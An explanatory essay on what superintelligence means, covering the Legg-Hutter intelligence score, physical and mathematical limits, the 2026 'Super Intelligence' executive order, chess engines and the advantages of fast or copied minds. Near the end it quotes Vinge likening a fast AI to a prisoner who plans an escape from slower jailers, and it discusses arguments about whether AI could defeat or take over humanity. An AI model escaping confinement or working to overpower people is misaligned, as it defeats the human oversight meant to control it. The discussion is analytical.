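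The score is the agent's average performance across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit environment counts 1/1,024 as much as a 10-bit one. Equal weights would not give a finite total, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify their choice of weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They note that some human intelligence tests also rely on this principle, such as Raven's matrices, where the right answer continues the simplest pattern in a row of shapes.

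The score rewards breadth. Stockfish would do very well in environments that amount to chess and get very little from the rest.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world and assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones. After each observation, it updates these probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the environments that remain plausible. Someone has to specify how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. AIXI tries something unfamiliar whenever the information is likely to lead to more reward later, so it needs no separate rule for curiosity.

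AIXI is the best agent on average but not in every environment. A dedicated chess program would presumably beat AIXI in their first few games, while AIXI was still working out the rules. AIXI is also uncomputable, so no real computer could run it. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not a direct guide to building a modern engine.

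### No natural threshold

The Legg-Hutter score supports the idea that intelligence is a continuum, with AIXI at the upper end and people somewhere below it. Nothing in the formula makes the human level special, so the formula gives no reason to expect machines to stop there.

For the same reason, the scale cannot show where superintelligence begins. It has no gap or bend between AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues accept this and argue that the continuum justifies their rough definitions, because all that matters is a significant difference in score between AGI and ASI. Their choice of tens of thousands of experts and ten years is reasonable, but a thousand experts and five years would be too.

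Chojecki rates AI systems on ten measurable axes, including planning, memory and economic output, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean. A system has to pass fixed thresholds to reach each level. This scale is easier to test than a sum over all computable environments, but Chojecki still had to choose the axes and the thresholds.

### Objections to the score

One technical criticism is that *K*(*m*) depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure the length of programs. A small invented example shows how this can change a ranking. It has two agents and three environments, with programs far shorter than real ones:

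| Environment | Weight, machine A | Weight, machine B | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Trading | 1/32 | 1/64 | 0 | 0.5 |

Although the agents behave the same way in both cases, the generalist wins by 0.11 to 0.06 on machine A and the specialist wins by 0.25 to 0.15 on machine B, where chess happens to have a short program.

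Two universal machines can disagree about an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because each can imitate the other by running an interpreter of fixed length. The usual defence is that this difference is negligible for very complex environments. But most of the score comes from simple environments, where the difference matters most, and a disagreement of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Genewein and colleagues concede that the problem may have practical effects.

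*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the definition a "conscientious effort" but rejects its appeal to Occam's razor. Genewein and colleagues answer such doubts by arguing that the preference for simplicity follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory. Even if they are right, Occam's razor concerns what to believe. It may be sensible to try the simplest explanation first, but that does not mean success at simple tasks shows more intelligence than success at complicated ones.

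The weighting also makes the score a poor guide to usefulness. A simulation of a hospital would need a very long program, so running a hospital well would add almost nothing to an agent's score, while a game about repeating a short pattern could add a lot. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the environments to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, and someone would have to decide which tasks interest people, as Bostrom's "domains of interest" also requires.

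The theory also has gaps. AIXI considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable, so it cannot treat itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world. According to Genewein and colleagues, Meulemans and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with a version whose agents can reason about environments containing other agents like them. The formula also ignores computing resources, so two agents that behave identically get the same score even if one needs a laptop and the other a data centre. For all these reasons, the score cannot settle whether a particular system is an ASI, though it is useful for thinking about intelligence far beyond the human level.

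### What a superintelligence could not do

"Superhuman" only means better than people, and people are far from able to do everything. Genewein and colleagues list several kinds of limit that would apply to any ASI.

Some limits come from physics. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a message between computers on opposite sides of the Earth takes at least about a fifteenth of a second, however clever the system is. Physics also limits how fast a computer can run, how much information fits in a given space, and how little energy it takes to erase a bit. These limits also apply to human brains, so they leave room for minds far more capable than ours.

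Time is a more practical limit. A researcher who wants to know whether a drug prevents disease over ten years may have to wait ten years, unless a simulation or an early warning sign is accurate enough to replace the trial. The same goes for economies, ecosystems and other systems too complex to simulate precisely. Building things also takes time, energy and materials. These delays are a problem for Genewein and colleagues' own definition, which requires an ASI to do the same tasks about ten times faster than the experts. That may be impossible when most of the time is spent waiting for cells to grow or concrete to set, so the speed requirement makes sense only for the thinking part of the work.

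An ASI would also have incomplete information. Instruments have finite precision, and in a system like the weather, small errors in today's measurements grow into large errors in later forecasts. Even AIXI, which makes the fewest prediction mistakes on average, makes some, because it has to learn about its environment from observations.

Other limits are mathematical. No program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Some other problems are solvable in principle, but available methods would take too long. Trying every possible 128-bit encryption key at a billion billion keys per second would take about ten trillion years. A superintelligence could not make this search much faster by thinking harder, but it might find a flaw in the encryption that made the search unnecessary. Such limits also tend to describe the worst case, and approximate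 solutions often work well in practice.

Some supposed limits are conjectures and could be false. The exponential time hypothesis, for example, holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues say that AI systems have recently produced candidate refutations of it.

These limits rule out an all-powerful machine, but they settle few of the questions people ask. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to tell from these limits whether an ASI could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. It would be a mistake to assume that an ASI could do these things because it was superintelligent, or to treat the speed of light as evidence that it could not.

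### "Super Intelligence" as a brand

Companies often use "superintelligence" to describe a goal. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, and Meta's Superintelligence Labs both took their names from a technology that nobody had built.

The meaning of "superintelligence" can shift within a single interview. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), Guy Zidkia, the head of the company mylo AI, first defines it much as Bostrom does, as intelligence that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. He then describes it as AI that can surpass human capabilities "across multiple disciplines" instead of just one. The second definition is much easier to meet, and the leading models of late 2026 may already meet it.

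By contrast, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, warns of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". It is unclear what the number measures, and he is probably using it for emphasis. On the Legg-Hutter scale, such a gap may be impossible. AIXI has the maximum score, so the gap could exist only if humans scored no more than a thousandth of that, and nobody knows whether they do.

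The US government uses the term most loosely. President Donald Trump said in a speech to the United Nations on September 22, 2026 that he wanted to rename AI "super intelligence". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out the next day that this was already a technical term. Trump also held a poll on his social network, Truth Social, in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

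The proposal became Executive Order 14434 on September 29. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other official documents. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate accord on SI. Stanciuc found the signatures of six of them, including Google's Sundar Pichai and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, on the pages that Trump posted online.

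Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order gives SI the meaning that federal law already gives to AI, so the standard a system has to meet is no higher. The definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define, including spam filters and Stockfish. On the DeepMind grid, superintelligence is only the bottom cell of the general column, while the order's definition covers nearly the whole table.

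Existing laws, regulations and contracts still use the term "AI". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* (2026), expects that organisations will have to track both terms, which will only sometimes cover the same systems. The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition of SI.

In early December, Giella found that officials were mostly complying, but some agencies were mixing the terms. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but six of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science still had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

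The same political demand can mean very different things depending on which definition is used. Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress that week to ban superintelligence. Such a ban would apply to something that does not exist yet if the word is used in Bostrom's sense, but it would include spam filters if the word is used as in the executive order. Representative Ted Lieu of California predicted that Congress would not adopt the term "SI" except for frontier language models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". That usage is much closer to the technical meaning, though "near" would include some systems that fall short of the bar.

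## What chess engines show about superhuman ability

Machines have been better than people at chess for longer than at almost any other difficult mental skill. A chess engine (a program that plays chess) is narrow AI, so it cannot show what a general system would be like. But chess has a numerical scale for skill, and researchers can switch off parts of an engine to see what each contributes. This makes chess useful for studying how far a machine can surpass people and what its advantage consists of.

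### How Elo ratings work

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number that rises when a player does better than expected and falls when the player does worse. If player A has the rating *Ra* and player B has *Rb*, then A's expected score in a game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Rb* − *Ra*)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to 0.91. The expected score depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged.

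The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts Stockfish at 3700 and the human record, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. The difference is 818 points, which gives

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−818/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.009) ≈ 0.99

Over 100 games, Stockfish would score about 99 points and Carlsen at his peak about one, probably from two draws.

A rating difference predicts results but doesn't measure how much more one player understands than another. Large differences are also hard to estimate. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke matched Stockfish against Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, and Stockfish won all 1,000 games. The rating formula gives an expected score of exactly 1 only for an infinite rating difference, so the match showed that Rebel was worse but not by how much.

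Raters solve this with a chain of intermediate players. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, they can estimate A's lead over C even if A and C never play a close game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, points out that this assumes the ordering is transitive. In rock-paper-scissors, where every choice loses to another, ratings would predict nothing. Chess is transitive enough for ratings to work well.

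### Why 3700 and 2882 are not on quite the same scale

Chess engines get their ratings mostly from games against other engines, while people get theirs from games against people. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, for example, runs programs against one another on standard hardware, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes. Hardly anyone now arranges serious games between engines and people, because the engine is sure to win, so there is little data for comparing the two rating scales. Ratings also differ between engine lists. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes one that had Stockfish at 3652 in April 2026 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, at 3444.

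A DeepMind experiment shows how much a program's rating can depend on its opponents. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had one neural network play fast games on the website Lichess. Its rating reached 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. If the two ratings were comparable, the rating formula would give the network an expected score of 97% against itself.

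Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, which gives the network time to mishandle a winning position. The two groups rarely meet, so their ratings may have drifted apart. And programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

The 818-point gap could therefore be wrong by hundreds of points, but Stockfish's expected score would change little. It would be 0.95 if the true gap were 500 points and 0.998 if it were 1,100.

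### Search and evaluation

A chess engine has two basic tasks. *Search* means working through possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those replies. *Evaluation* means judging how good a position is without looking further ahead. Every engine that searches also needs some evaluation, because it can almost never follow every sequence of moves to the end of the game.

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three by each side) produces 30⁶, or about 730 million, sequences. Looking eight ahead produces about 656 billion. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second in 1997, according to *Chess*, a post on the blog Coding Horror. At that speed, it would have needed about four seconds to look six moves ahead and almost an hour to look eight ahead.

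Engines avoid most of this work by pruning. Once an engine finds a reply that refutes a move, it can drop the move without examining the other replies. In the best case, pruning roughly doubles how far ahead an engine can look in a given time. Even so, Deep Blue's strength came mainly from computing power, including 480 chips made only for chess. No person examines more than a few positions a second, so Kasparov must have nearly matched the machine through much better judgment about which positions mattered.

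AlphaZero relied more on judgment than earlier engines did. Its neural network estimates who is winning and suggests promising moves, and its search concentrates on those. In the match DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth of Stockfish's roughly 60 million, but won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six. The rest were draws, so its lead was only about 50 Elo points.

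AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, but it used more than a thousandth of the computing. Running its large neural network on one position took far more arithmetic than Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation did, and AlphaZero had Google's specialised chips to do it. The match showed that doing more computation on each position could beat examining more positions.

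Ruoss and colleagues measured the two ingredients separately by having programs play each other with and without search. All the ratings below come from the same tournament, so they can be compared with one another but not with human ratings.

| Program | Evaluation only | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| DeepMind's searchless network | 2299 | n/a |
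| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | n/a | 2711 |

A modest search added 478 rating points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela, enough to give each an expected score above 0.9 against the same network without search. But Leela without search came within 52 points of AlphaZero with search, so a good enough evaluation of positions can replace much of the calculation.

The designs have since converged. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small, fast neural network, but it still searches far more positions than Leela. On the April 2026 list, it was about 200 points ahead. Heavy search therefore remained useful after AlphaZero's victory, and the strongest engine combines it with learned judgment.

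### Judgment as stored calculation

The searchless network in the table complicates the distinction, because it learned its judgment from Stockfish, an engine that searches. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one processor 8,864 days, or about 24 years. They trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the estimates directly from the board. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score.

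The network had compressed a huge amount of calculation into something that looks like intuition, rather than simply memorising the answers. It solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, about the same as AlphaZero with search, even though almost none of the puzzle positions were in its training data. Memorised answers would not be enough in full games either, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before.

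The compression was imperfect, leaving the network about 400 points weaker than the version of Stockfish used to train it. The network could also be very bad at finishing won games. If one move led to checkmate in three and another to checkmate in five, it scored both as certain wins, and it might switch plans on the next turn because it had no record of its earlier moves. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them were clearly winning, so the network's rating of 2895 against people depends slightly on search.

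Anyone who hopes to split superhuman chess neatly into "mere speed" and "real understanding" has a problem here. The same calculation can take place during the game, where it looks like brute force, or beforehand, where it ends up as good judgment. (Something similar is presumably true of grandmasters, whose intuition comes from years of analysis.)

Jones measured how much training compute can substitute for compute used to choose moves in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style players of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the 9×9 board, a player trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much compute during play. Where extra training still helped, a tenfold increase added about 500 Elo points, and a player with twice its opponent's compute won about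 two-thirds of the time.

Jones noticed that a very simple model gives the same two-thirds win rate. In this model, each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent has a two-thirds chance of winning. More compute may similarly give a Hex player a larger pool of strategies to pick from, though Jones concedes that the match may be a coincidence.

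He also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a player had hit on some key insight, but found only smooth improvement. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. In these games, at least, very strong play seems to build up gradually from computation, with no visible shift to a different kind of player.

### A better program on an old computer

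Much of the progress of chess engines since Deep Blue came from better programs, not just faster hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested this with Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine without a neural network, by limiting the number of positions it could examine to imitate older computers. He first estimated that it would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC. After measuring the engine's speed more directly, he revised this in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) to a PC from 1997, the year Deep Blue won. Actual PC programs did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress.

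Stockfish 8 had a rating of 2977, somewhat above Kasparov's, when it searched about 136,500 positions per move. Deep Blue searched that many in less than a thousandth of a second. The comparison is rough, since it mixes engine and human ratings and programs count positions differently, but these problems are much too small to explain the whole gap in positions searched. Stockfish 8 was far better at choosing which lines to examine, a search skill that does not depend on raw speed.

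Hippke's second test also shows how quickly the value of speed can fall:

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Gain from 16 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1903 | |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 899 |
| 1.09 million | 3205 | |
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 97 |

At the bottom of the range, a sixteenfold increase in speed raised the engine's play from club level to near world-champion level. At the top, the same increase added less than 100 rating points. The individual steps are noisy, and another engine, Houdini 3, kept gaining for longer before its curve flattened, so the exact shape depends partly on the program. Draws probably also contribute to the flattening, because when both sides rarely make a losing mistake, the better player has few chances to win and the ratings bunch together. The flattening may therefore reflect the limited room for improvement in chess more than a general limit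 on the usefulness of speed.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If a chess engine's advantage came only from calculation, people could learn little from it except individual moves. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the engine also uses concepts that the best human players lack, and whether those players can learn them.

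They started from AlphaZero's internal activity, the long list of numbers that its network computes for each position. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered. They then looked for a *concept*, which they defined as a set of weights **v** satisfying

**v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ at every step *t*

where **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the network's activity along the good line and the worse one. Put simply, **v** picks out a pattern that is stronger throughout the good plan than throughout the bad one. The method favours patterns that involve few numbers, to keep out irrelevant detail.

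Most patterns found this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. First they checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in the relevant positions. They trained the earlier version on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because those patterns were not distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human games.

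The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
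| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster placed a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to attack a knight, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance had weakened the shelter around Black's king, so the detour helped White even though it looks like a waste of time. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a terrible trade, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

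The human results are encouraging but weak. There were only four participants and usually four puzzles per concept at each stage, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. There was also no control group, so the grandmasters' scores might have risen because studying any set of strange AlphaZero moves prompted them to look for strange moves, even if they hadn't learned a particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players who search for unobvious ideas for a living are less open to such prompting. The experiment with the machine student had a control, and training on examples of a concept worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters studying random positions would have made the human result much more convincing.

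The study makes it likely that people can learn part of what makes AlphaZero superhuman. It cannot show how large a part, because its filters selected concepts that a weaker player could learn. Other studies give mixed evidence on how closely chess networks' concepts match human ones. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many familiar human concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for such concepts in a searchless chess network of the same size as DeepMind's. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones.

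A grandmaster who learned all of these ideas would still have to calculate at human speed. Knowing that a queen sacrifice might work is much less useful without the ability to check whether it does.

### Fortresses

An engine can be far stronger than any person and still misjudge positions that a beginner understands. The standard example is a *fortress*, a position where the weaker side has fewer pieces but the stronger side cannot break through. The essay on Stockfish gives a case in which White has extra rooks that it cannot use, while Black only has to keep moving the king back and forth. A person sees that White will never make progress, but Stockfish rates White as winning because White has more pieces and its search finds no line in which that advantage disappears. It corrects itself only when the search reaches the fifty-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw after 50 moves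 by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

According to the essay, Leela does no better on these positions. But *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a neural network that finds the only drawing move in one fortress position and correctly evaluates it as a draw.

One reply to the essay explains why the weakness has lasted. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a long series of test games, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them has not added enough strength to justify the extra code. If so, someone could build a version that handles fortresses but is slightly weaker overall. The essayist agrees that a fix is probably possible but thinks the flaw goes deeper, because an engine evaluates a position piecemeal while a person can take in the whole. They could both be right, since the engine lacks an ability that people have, but this rarely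 affects its results.

An Elo rating averages over the positions that come up in play, so a blind spot in rare positions barely affects it. People still judge some positions better than Stockfish does, so it would fail a strict reading of Good's definition even within chess. It passes easily if the test is winning games. The essay concludes that an AI could likewise defeat humanity without being better at everything. That is a reasonable warning against taking comfort from an AI's odd failures. But people cannot easily steer Stockfish into a fortress, and an opponent in a less tightly defined contest might have more ways to exploit a weakness.

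### Starting without a queen

Chess players of very different strength often play at *odds*, meaning that the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. These games show roughly how much material it takes to offset superior skill.

An amateur rated roughly 1100 played Stockfish 14, whose estimated rating was 3549, with some of the engine's pieces removed. In a normal game, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of less than one in a million. He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and two out of four when it started without its bishops. When it started without a rook, he needed about 50 games to get his first win, and when it started without a knight, he lost every game.

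He tried to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, he started with 39 points against the engine's 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, a proportionally larger advantage, and give the engine fewer pieces to set traps with.

The missing rook helped him less than its value suggests. A resource helps only if the weaker player can use it before the stronger player takes it away, and a rook usually does little until late in the game. He therefore played the opening on nearly equal terms, and by the time his extra rook could have mattered, Stockfish had usually won back most of his advantage.

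The same handicap is also worth more rating points between stronger players. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, rated about 2400, estimates that he would have even chances against a player rated 600 points below him if he started without a knight. Between young children, he estimates, a knight is worth only about 50 points, because they will soon lose pieces by accident anyway. In 2020, the engine Komodo beat grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down.

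These games show that the more intelligent side does not always win. But they probably overstate how easily material beats skill, because Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will find the best reply. That is a poor way to play from a queen down against someone who often won't. An engine designed for odds games would set more traps, and programmers have built Leela-based engines that do this very well. So the handicap that makes a contest even depends on what the stronger player has prepared for, as well as on its strength.

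### Whether the world is like chess

*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of superintelligence, is a parable about a man who cannot see how much better other chess players are than he is. Mr. Humman, a small-town amateur, believes he has reached the "top tier" of chess. He thinks players at that level merely have different strengths, such as a particular opening or tactic, so no single number could rank them.

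When an International Master named Mr. Assi visits the town, Humman puts his chances against him at 40%. Tessa, a young woman, points out that a 40% chance against a player rated 2400 would require a rating of 2330, which Humman does not have. He loses badly, blames luck, and proposes that he and Assi form a team to make up for each other's weaknesses.

Tessa has the stronger argument about ratings. An Elo score requires only that some players reliably beat others after all their separate skills and bad nights' sleep have had their effect. It does not require a "little generic engine" in anyone's head. Everyone does have different strengths, as Humman says, but it does not follow that he has one that would help Assi. For example, people can recognize fortresses that Stockfish misses, but this would still not help Carlsen score more than about one point in 100 against it.

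The parable is a good answer to the claim that superhuman intelligence is impossible because intelligence has many parts. It is a weaker argument about any particular task outside chess. Assi himself admits that Humman could teach him a great deal about other things, because the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth".

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman build their case on that difference in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. Chess has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and the result is never in dispute. A program can play out a plan, return to the earlier position and try another, millions of times, as AlphaZero did. Nobody can do this with a war or a company. Outside games, a long plan also depends on many people whose reactions are hard to predict, so small errors grow until even an excellent forecaster does no better than a simple rule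 of thumb. In the same way, powerful computers greatly improve a weather forecast for the next few days but add almost nothing to one for a particular day next year.

Barak and Edelman conclude that superior intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans get longer. They expect AI to be much more valuable as an engineer than as a chief executive, because people can check an engineer's design before building it, while a ten-year strategy takes ten years to test. They think an AI with long-term goals should be compared with people who have their own powerful AI tools for short-term work, not with unaided humans. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an edge over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

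Part of their evidence comes from Swedish army test scores. Doctors averaged 7.4 on the test's scale, compared with 6.7 for chief executives of large firms and 6.2 for mayors, although the executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Their argument is that if raw cognitive ability were the key to long-term leadership, firms would pick leaders from the very top of the range. This is thin support for a claim about superintelligence. Firms choose executives for many other reasons, including connections and willingness to do the job. The scores also compare people who differ by only a fraction of the normal human spread, so they cannot show how a mind far outside the human range would perform.

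Planning well doesn't require predicting the final outcome. Stockfish can rarely calculate from the opening to the end of the game. It makes a slightly better choice than its opponent, evaluates the new position, and repeats the process. An AI that ran a company could similarly revise its plans every hour without predicting the next decade, and many small advantages might add up to a large one. Barak and Edelman's best reply is that people with good AI tools could also make those short-term choices well.

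Chess offers some evidence against that reply. Teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would now add nothing. A human chief executive with AI advisers might likewise improve on the machine's decisions at first and later only approve them. But running a company differs from chess, where everyone agrees on what winning means. A company's owners may disagree about whether they want profit this year or growth over ten years, and a better forecast would not settle that.

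The size of the engines' lead is also specific to chess. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can force a draw against any opponent, including a superintelligence. Jones found that in Hex the gap between random and perfect play grew by about 500 Elo points with each increase in board size. On the boards he tested, his best programs already played perfectly, so no player could be stronger. How far the best human can be surpassed has to be assessed separately for drug design, persuasion and military strategy, and most of these fields have no Elo scale to measure it.

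## How far speed and numbers can go

Chess engines have an advantage over people partly because they calculate faster. A general AI system could have a similar advantage at almost any mental work, even if its reasoning were no better than a person's, because engineers can run a program on faster computers or run many copies of it. Bostrom's 2014 book names both possibilities. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster, and a *collective superintelligence* combines many smaller minds. The definition in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* requires the whole to perform vastly better than any existing thinker or group across many very general fields.

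In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) called fast human-level thinking "weak superhumanity". He doubted that anyone could keep such a mind confined. He compared it to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, and who could spend five years planning an escape while less than three minutes passed for them. "Weak" describes only the quality of the mind's thinking, so such a mind could still be very powerful.

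Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power. AI can take in and produce information faster, and today's language models already read several books in seconds. It can think faster, by doing each step sooner or more steps at once. It can have a larger working memory, and it can move to a better computer. Engineers can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. Identical systems can share what each one learns by pooling the adjustments training makes to them.

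Copying may matter most. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. Bostrom pointed out on the website Edge that a copied AI starts with all the knowledge of its predecessors.

### A thousand years in one

A mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a person lives through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, or nearly three years a day. Bostrom, quoted in the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), writes that a mind running at 10,000 times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that at a million times human speed it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

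*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the hardware figures behind such numbers. Computer components could run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. These figures cover only the components, and a program might need far more steps than a brain to reach the same thought.

To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a teacup falling off a table would seem to take about an hour to reach the floor. A signal takes a fifteenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind running at a million times human speed. Sandberg (2018) notes that computing power is still far from any fundamental limit, but that communication has already reached its speed limit. A very fast mind would therefore have to fit in a small space or wait what feels like hours for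 signals to travel between its parts.

More subjective time also doesn't guarantee more progress. Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. An extra thousand years would probably help a mathematician more than a geologist who couldn't examine any new rocks.

### Waiting for experiments

The geologist's problem has a simple formula, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl's name is attached to because of his work on the limits of parallel computing. If a fraction *f* of a project speeds up *s* times and the rest does not speed up at all, the whole project speeds up by

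*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, it takes a little over three days, but the experiments still take a year. The whole project is then about 9.9 times faster (1 / (0.1 + 0.0009)). Making the thinking a million times faster would raise this only to 10.0.

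| Share of the project spent waiting | Overall speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 9.9 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 0.1% | 500 |
| None | 1,000 |

Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI requires a system to do the experts' work about ten times faster, so the project in the example would not quite meet it.

Amdahl's law gives the right answer for a fixed plan, but a fast thinker would start by changing the plan to reduce the waiting time. A researcher with more than 100 times as long to think between experiments would probably choose them better and need fewer. Some experiments can run at the same time, and a good simulation can replace others. If better planning halved the waiting in the example, the speed-up would rise to almost 20.

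### A thousand attempts at one problem

Numbers help in a different way, by allowing more attempts. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

With *p* = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 63% when *k* = 1,000 and 95% when *k* = 3,000. A system that almost always fails can become fairly reliable if someone can run it often enough. But if *p* = 0, no number of attempts will produce a success, and a tiny *p* is nearly as bad. If *p* is one in a billion, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is about one in a million.

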